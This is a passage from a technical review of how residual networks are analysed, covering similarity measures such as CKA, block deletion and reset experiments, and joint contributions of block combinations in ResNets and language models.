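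This measure would separate channels A and C from the opening example. The next layer gives C zero weight, so C's gradients are all zero and don't match A's. But the measure doesn't distinguish channels that support an answer from channels that oppose it. If C's weight were −1, its gradients would be A's with the signs reversed. Reversing the signs of two vectors leaves their dot product unchanged, so A and C would score as identical despite having opposite effects.

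Tang and colleagues trained 33 ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers. They expected networks trained on the same data to be the most similar, the two CIFAR sets to be closer to each other than to the house numbers, and CIFAR-10 to be closer to the house numbers than CIFAR-100 was, because both of those tasks have ten classes. The combined measure met all three expectations, while activations alone gave low and uninterpretable scores between different datasets. The expectations are reasonable, but meeting them is not an independent test of function. The researchers measured only at block outputs, to keep their graphs readable, so the results don't show whether gradients would reveal differences between branches.

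Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, proposes comparing neurons by when they are active. A neuron's activation region is the set of inputs for which it is active, and on a sample of images this becomes a list of ones and zeros. The distance between two neurons is

1 − (number of images that activate both) / (number that activate at least one)

In the opening example, one image activates both A and B, and three activate at least one of them, so the distance between A and B is 2/3. To compare two layers, the method pairs their neurons so that the total distance is as small as possible.

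Comparing activation regions avoids two of CKA's problems. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's output by 10 doesn't change when it is active, so the rescaling that lowered CKA to 0.20 would leave the distance between activation regions at zero. The method can also distinguish a layer with one feature per channel from a layer that mixes features. In the earlier example of wheels and dogs' faces, CKA between the inner and output channels was exactly 1, but the best pairing of those channels has distances of 1/2 and 1/3.

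The region does not capture how strongly a neuron responds or how later layers use that response. Channels A and C have a distance of 0, so despite its name, the metric describes when neurons respond, not their functional roles. In a ResNet, the metric best suits the inner activations, because a negative value at the branch output means that the branch is lowering a channel, not that the channel is inactive.

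### What similarity scores are useful for

CKA can still be useful, and Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to discredit it. They note that some of the transformations they studied may not occur in many applications. They are mainly concerned about models whose training is unknown or inconsistent, such as downloaded models, and they recommend using several measures together.

CKA is also easy to compute, since it needs no labels or training, only the activations for a set of images. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that linear CKA between ImageNet models stabilized with about 10,000 images, or ten per class. Nguyen and colleagues' method processes the images in small batches, so the activations don't all have to fit in memory. To compare every block output of one ResNet-50 with every block output of another, stitching would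 require training 256 separate maps, while CKA would require only one pass of the images through each network.

CKA is also good at locating corresponding layers. Kornblith and colleagues used it to match layers across training runs almost perfectly, and Ding and colleagues found that it could tell layer 7 of another copy of BERT from layers 4 and 10 of the same copy. This helps experimenters decide which layers to exchange when they transfer parts between networks.

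The scores can also suggest where to intervene. In Grigg and colleagues' comparison, the middle blocks had similar outputs but dissimilar branches, so those branches are natural candidates for a transplant. Low scores are safer to use this way than high ones. A low score that reflects only noise or scale leads to a wasted experiment, but a researcher who treats a high score as proof of equivalence will skip the experiment that could have revealed a difference like the one between channels A and C.

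## What deleting and resetting blocks shows

The simplest ablation in a residual network is to delete a whole branch and leave the skip connection in place. The block then outputs x instead of x + F(x), and the next block still receives a tensor of the right shape. Researchers have done this since 2016 but still disagree about what the results mean.

### Deleting and reordering blocks

The debate began when Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted single branches from a trained 110-layer pre-activation ResNet with 54 blocks. Deleting any single layer of VGG, a convolutional network without skip connections, reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to that of guessing. In the ResNet, only deleting the branch of a downsampling block made a noticeable difference, and the difference was modest. Removing downsampling blocks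 also tended to reduce accuracy the most in a 200-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet.

Veit and colleagues explained the contrast by counting paths. Written out in full, two blocks compute

y = x + F₁(x) + F₂(x + F₁(x))

In a network with two residual blocks, a signal can pass through both branches, either one, or neither, which makes four paths. A network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths, and deleting one branch leaves half of them intact. VGG has only one path, so deleting a layer breaks it.

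They compared the paths to an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged. An ensemble gets gradually worse as it loses members, and so did the ResNet. Deleting 10 of its 54 branches raised its error from about 6% to around 20%, and deleting 20 caused severe damage. Swapping random pairs of blocks also increased the error gradually. The comparison is loose, though, because ten deletions were enough to more than triple the error.

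Short paths seemed to matter most. More than 95% of the paths go through 19 to 35 branches, but the gradient shrinks with every branch. Almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 branches, which make up 0.45% of all paths. To test whether training needs the longer paths, Veit and colleagues trained a network using only 23 of its 54 blocks, chosen at random for each batch. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training.

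Two other papers developed the idea. In *Multi-Residual Networks*, Abdi and Nahavandi (2016) built a 14-layer network with ten parallel branches in each block. Its error was 6.42%, close to the 6.61% of a 110-layer ResNet with as many parameters. This shows that a shallow network can match a deep one, but it doesn't show that the two work in the same way. In *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, Littwin and Wolf (2016) argued that the ensemble's effective capacity changes during training, mainly through the learned scale of batch normalisation.

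### Blocks as successive refinements

The path account doesn't explain how blocks in a shortened network cope with inputs they never received in training. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that all the blocks in a stage estimate the same features. The first block produces a rough estimate and the others improve it. If one of these later blocks is missing, the next block receives a slightly worse version of the features it expects. New features appear only between stages, which would explain why downsampling blocks are hard to remove.

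Suppose a feature has the value a after some block and A at the end of the stage. The account predicts that a − A averages zero over many images. Greff and colleagues tested this in a ResNet-50 with 5,000 ImageNet images. The averages were close to zero in the first three stages, but blocks in the last stage underestimated the features. The spread of the errors fell from block to block.

Neither result is strong evidence for refinement. An average near zero shows that later branches add about as much to a channel as they take away, which would also be true if they replaced its feature with an unrelated one of the same average strength. Because A is unknown, the spread has to be measured around a substitute, and the obvious one is the output of the stage's last block. Successive outputs would usually get closer to that output whatever the blocks were doing, because fewer contributions remain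 to be added.

Jastrzębski and colleagues made the idea more precise in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream, a small branch output F changes the loss by about F · g. With F = (0.1, −0.2) and g = (−1, 1), the change is −0.1 − 0.2 = −0.3. Training should therefore favour branch outputs that point against the gradient. They found that the cosine similarity between F and g was negative for every block, especially the later ones. But it was only about −0.1 for the last block of a ResNet-110, so about 1% of the branch output's squared length lay along the gradient.

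They also deleted single blocks from four designs trained on CIFAR-10:

| Design | Blocks | Projections between stages | Effect of deleting the first blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 54 | yes | not drastic |
| Wide ResNet | 12 | yes | not drastic |
| One resolution throughout | 10 | no | catastrophic |
| Average pooling between stages | 30 | no | catastrophic |

In the two designs without projections, the first branch's output was up to twice as long as its input. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that the early blocks have to transform the representation when no projection does. So a block's position alone doesn't determine how much removing it harms the network's performance.

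If late blocks all performed the same refinement, they should also be able to share weights. When the researchers made every block from the fifth onwards in each stage of a ResNet-110 use the same weights, performance was poor. Giving each block its own batch normalisation brought the error down to 6.62%, close to the 6.13% of an ordinary ResNet-110 with three times as many parameters. The researchers also ran the last block 20 extra times, scaling its output down to keep the activations from exploding. Accuracy on test images near the decision boundary rose from 43% to 53%, a gain of about five images out of about 51. These results suggest that late blocks do similar but not identical work.

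### Shared directions across depth

Li and Papyan compared what different branches do to their inputs. A branch is nonlinear, but for very small changes around an image's activations it behaves like a matrix. Singular value decomposition breaks this matrix into input directions, matching output directions, and a gain for each pair. In trained ResNets, a block's strongest input and output directions lined up with each other and with those of other blocks, which they call residual alignment. More directions aligned when the network had more classes to distinguish.

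In a network of 16 fully connected blocks, the largest gain in block i was close to 1/i after the first few blocks. A simplified calculation shows what this would do. Suppose every block acts on one shared direction, and an activation starts with length 1 along it:

- Block 1 adds all of what it reads, so the length becomes 2.
- Block 2 adds half, so it becomes 2 + 1 = 3.
- Block 3 adds a third, so it becomes 3 + 1 = 4.

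Each block moves the activation one step along a straight line, and after 16 blocks its length is 17. Li and Papyan observed roughly this pattern of equal steps. Deleting block 8 would reduce the final length to 15.1, and deleting block 1 would halve it to 8.5, but neither would change its direction. Reordering the blocks would change nothing, because each one multiplies the length by a fixed factor. This model therefore reproduces the tolerance for deletion and reordering without an ensemble of paths.

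Real networks are less regular. Li and Papyan trained their networks with an unusually strong penalty on large weights, which strengthens the alignment, and their convolutional networks reached only 87% to 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Alignment disappeared in networks without skip connections and became stronger when training skipped random blocks. The alignment also concerns only the strongest directions. In the convolutional networks with one resolution, a branch has 16,384 input dimensions, and the branches may behave quite differently in the weaker directions.

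### Resetting trained layers

Deletion tests whether the network needs a branch at all. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) tested whether the network needs what the branch has learned. They trained a network, reset one layer's weights to their values before training, and measured the error without further training. In a second version, they used fresh random weights instead. They called a layer ambient if the reset barely increased the error, and critical otherwise.

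The critical layers were the early ones in VGG networks but were spread across the stages in ResNets. The table gives error rates for ResNets. Every block except the first in each stage was reset, one at a time. The last column is for a network built without any of those blocks and trained from scratch.

| Network | Data | Unaltered | One block reset (average) | Built without these blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
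| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 8.4% | 9.8% | 9.2% |
| ResNet-152 | CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 34.7% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 31.7% | 32.4% | 41.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the network performs almost as well without these blocks. On ImageNet, resetting one block of ResNet-152 lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point on average, but a network without any of them does almost ten points worse. A group of blocks can therefore matter even when resetting one of them has little effect. Resetting all the individually robust blocks at once also seriously damaged the deeper CIFAR-10 ResNets, although resetting every other block did much less damage.

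Zhang and colleagues also measured how far each layer's weights had moved during training. In a small fully connected network that recognises handwritten digits, resetting the first layer to its initial weights destroyed the network's accuracy, while resetting later layers had little effect. Neither the average nor the largest distance that a layer's weights had moved was obviously related to this difference, so these layer-level statistics did not reveal a layer's role.

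The distance is sometimes informative. In VGG-16, layers whose weights had moved less on average were more robust, though the largest distance was misleading. In a ResNet-50 trained without batch normalisation or a penalty on large weights, the weights of critical layers had moved slightly further. With both, the pattern was unclear.

Residual blocks that tolerated being reset to their initial weights also tolerated fresh random ones, unlike the layers of the digit network. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the skip path's signal dominates in these blocks, so a random branch adds only a little noise. Most of their networks had no batch normalisation and were less accurate as a result, but the networks that had it also had distinct critical and ambient layers. *Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training* (2021) reports that batch normalisation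 made speech recognition models less tolerant of resets, and that larger models had more ambient layers.

Accuracy can also hide changes, because a network can make different mistakes and still get the same number of images right. *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?* (2024) therefore compares all the class probabilities before and after randomising a layer.

### What two blocks do only together

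The ImageNet results suggest that blocks depend on one another, which removing them one at a time can't measure. To isolate what blocks A and B do only together, an experimenter runs the network with both, subtracts the results with each alone, and adds back the result with neither:

joint part = both − A alone − B alone + neither

The last term is needed because each single-block run also contains the input, so the two subtractions remove it once too often.

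Suppose the input is 1 and A adds 2. The table gives the output for two versions of B. One adds ReLU(x − 2), so it adds nothing unless its input x exceeds 2. The other adds half its input.

| Active blocks | B responds only above 2 | B adds half of its input |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | 3 | 3 |
| B alone | 1 | 1.5 |
| Both | 4 | 4.5 |
| Joint part | 4 − 3 − 1 + 1 = 1 | 4.5 − 3 − 1.5 + 1 = 1 |

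The joint part is 1 in both versions, but for different reasons. In the left column, B detects something that only A can provide, while in the right column, B amplifies its input the same way whether or not A is present. A joint part therefore shows that B's output depends on A, but not that B performs a different function when A is present.

The left column also shows that deleting blocks one at a time counts their joint part twice. Deleting A lowers the output from 4 to 1, and deleting B lowers it from 4 to 3. These losses of 3 and 1 add up to 4, but the two blocks together added only 3 to the input.

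With three blocks, the joint part is the output with all three, minus the outputs with each pair, plus the outputs with each block alone, minus the output with none. The same alternating sum works for any number of blocks. The number of blocks in a joint part is its order, and the parts of all orders add up exactly to the full network's output.

### Every combination of branches in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34

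In *Do ResNets Route?*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculated every joint part in two ResNets trained on ImageNet. They ran 10,000 images through all 256 on/off combinations of ResNet-18's eight branches. For ResNet-34, which has 16 branches, they ran 1,000 images through all 65,536 combinations.

They first tested the idea that the versions with deleted branches contribute separately to the prediction. An ensemble averages its members, so they averaged the outputs of all 256 versions of ResNet-18. The averaged output matched the full network's predicted class for only 0.6% of images. ResNet-18 is therefore not literally an ensemble of these versions, though Veit and colleagues had claimed only that ResNets behave like one.

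To see which orders dominate, Yan and colleagues squared the size of each joint part and summed the squares for each order. The sum peaked at order five in ResNet-18 and order ten in ResNet-34. For the predicted class's score in ResNet-18, orders four to six made up 72% of the total across all orders, and orders one to three made up 14%. These percentages don't measure shares of the network's output, because joint parts can overlap or cancel.

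The peaks seem to show intricate cooperation between many blocks, but simple amplification would produce almost the same pattern. Take eight blocks that each add g times their input, like the second version of B. Every joint part of order k then has a size proportional to gᵏ. Setting g to about 1.29 gives the average order of five that Yan and colleagues measured, and the rest of the pattern follows:

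| Orders | Amplification only | ResNet-18, predicted class | ResNet-18, all class scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 4 to 6 | 73% | 72% | 75% |

A similar g, about 1.27, gives the average order measured in ResNet-34. The peaks alone are therefore weak evidence of complicated cooperation, since large branches acting one after another would be enough to produce them. ResNets may still do more than amplify.

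Branch size also matters in the real networks. When Yan and colleagues multiplied every branch output by a factor below 1, lower orders became more important, but the predictions also changed. With branches at 95% of their normal size, ResNet-18 chose the same class as before for 94% of images. This fell to 73% of images at 80% size and 5% at half size.

The strongest joint parts also varied with the image. Images of the same class had more similar sets than images of different classes, and the difference nearly vanished when the researchers shuffled the labels. Yan and colleagues call this implicit routing, because all branches run for every image but different combinations matter most for different images. The variation was limited, however, as the strongest 13% or so for each image, judged by all class scores, overlapped heavily with the set for the whole dataset (0.87, where 1 is identical).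 Images that were difficult for the network did not involve noticeably more joint parts or higher orders.

### Joint computation in language models

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, used the same alternating sum on seven language models from the Pythia, OLMo and Amber families, which have public checkpoints from training. They treated each transformer layer, including its attention and feed-forward branches, as one unit. Running every combination of 32 layers would be impossible, so they studied groups of two to six neighbouring layers.

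They divided the size of each joint part by the size of the last layer's normal output to the stream. For pairs, this ratio averaged 0.30–0.43 in the earliest copy of each model and 0.52–0.80 at the end of training. For groups of six, it rose from 0.02–0.07 to 0.37–1.40 over the same period. The ratio can exceed 1 because it isn't a share of the normal output. A joint part of order six combines 32 versions of the last layer's output, adding half and subtracting the other half, and the result could be large if the layer responds erratically to unfamiliar inputs.

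To test whether the joint parts matter, Kim and Lim subtracted them from the stream right after the group's last layer. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length. Subtracting the joint part raised perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, more than subtracting the random vector did for every model and group size. For three layers of Pythia-6.9B, it multiplied perplexity by 809, compared with 2.0 for the random vector. For four layers of Amber-7B, the factors were only 1.1 and 1.04.

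A random vector is a lenient control, since most random directions may have little effect on later layers. Dam and Gopalakrishnan's control, a contribution from a different word, would be stricter. Subtracting the joint part computed at another word would show whether the damage depends on this particular joint part or whether any joint part would cause it.

Kim and Lim then compared joint computation with CKA. In all seven models, pairs of layers with more similar representations tended to have smaller joint parts, with rank correlations from −0.19 to −0.66. This partly supports the common practice of removing layers that resemble their neighbours. But the two measures sometimes lead to different choices of layers. The table shows perplexity after removing the two neighbouring layers that are safest to remove according to each measure.

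| Model | Unaltered | Smallest joint part | Highest CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 30.4 | 233.1 | 76.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 22.0 | 38.4 | 36.4 |
| OLMo-1B | 24.4 | 49.3 | 88.9 |
| Amber-7B | 11.0 | 23.8 | 55.7 |

CKA failed badly on Amber-7B, where removing the pair of layers with the lowest score gave a perplexity of 26.9, half the perplexity after removing the supposedly safest pair. Joint computation failed on Pythia-1B, where it selected two very early layers. A layer can contribute a lot by itself while interacting little with its neighbour, so a small joint part doesn't make the layer safe to remove.

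### Are the refinements independent?

Deleting a branch from a full network removes its own contribution and every joint part it belongs to. For most blocks in the 110-layer ResNet, this barely changed accuracy, so the joint parts must have been small, cancelled one another, or changed scores without changing many answers. This result appears to conflict with the large joint parts in ResNet-18.

Depth could explain the difference. ResNet-18 has only eight blocks, three of which are downsampling blocks. In a much deeper network each branch can be small, and normalisation makes it small from the start of training. In the amplification example, 54 blocks that each add a tenth of their input would have an average order of only about 1.3. Researchers can't check this by running every combination, because 54 branches have about 18 quadrillion combinations, but they could measure small groups of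 neighbouring blocks, as Kim and Lim did.

The evidence supports a limited version of the refinement account, in which late blocks within a stage of a very deep ResNet make small changes and are partly interchangeable. It doesn't show that these blocks are independent. Sharing weights between blocks reduces accuracy somewhat even with separate normalisation, blocks that can be removed individually can be essential as a group, and in the language models joint computation between blocks grew during training.

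### The objection to deletion

All these experiments test networks under conditions that never occurred in training. When a branch is missing, later layers receive unfamiliar inputs, and they may fail because of those inputs rather than because they lack information from the branch. Veit and colleagues expected this problem to make any network fail.

Stochastic depth provides some evidence on how much of the damage from deleting blocks comes from unfamiliar inputs. This method skips random blocks during training, so the network is trained with missing branches. If unfamiliar inputs were the main cause of damage, networks trained this way should tolerate deletion much better. They did only slightly better, mostly at the downsampling layers. This suggests that unfamiliar inputs are not a serious problem when deleting single blocks from very deep networks, although those deletions caused little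 damage even without stochastic depth.

It gives less reason to trust the joint parts in ResNet-18. The order-eight part depends on all 256 combinations of the eight branches, and 219 of those combinations lack at least three branches. Many of these 219 versions are probably too damaged to classify images, so the joint parts partly describe how a broken network behaves. Kim and Lim acknowledge that their method also creates artificial states, though they remove at most six neighbouring layers at a time.

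Replacing a branch's output with its average is gentler than deleting the branch. Suppose a branch adds between 2 and 4 to some channel, with an average of 3. Deleting the branch lowers the channel by 3 on average, which can take it outside the range that the next layer normally receives. Replacing the output with 3 removes only the variation between images. In an ordinary ResNet, setting γ to zero in the branch's last normalisation has almost the same effect. Each channel stays closer to its usual range, though the combination of activations may still be one that no real image produces.

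Neither deleting nor resetting a whole block shows which part of the branch mattered. Deleting a branch from ResNet-18 removes two convolutions, two normalisation layers and all the inner channels at once. The reset experiments on ResNets also reset each residual block as a whole. Testing the convolutions separately doesn't help, because they work in series. If either one outputs only zeros, the branch output no longer varies with the image, so the formula for joint parts would assign all the variation to the pair and none to either convolution. To find out which inner features matter, an experimenter has to replace individual inner channels, or groups of them, and leave the rest of the branch running.
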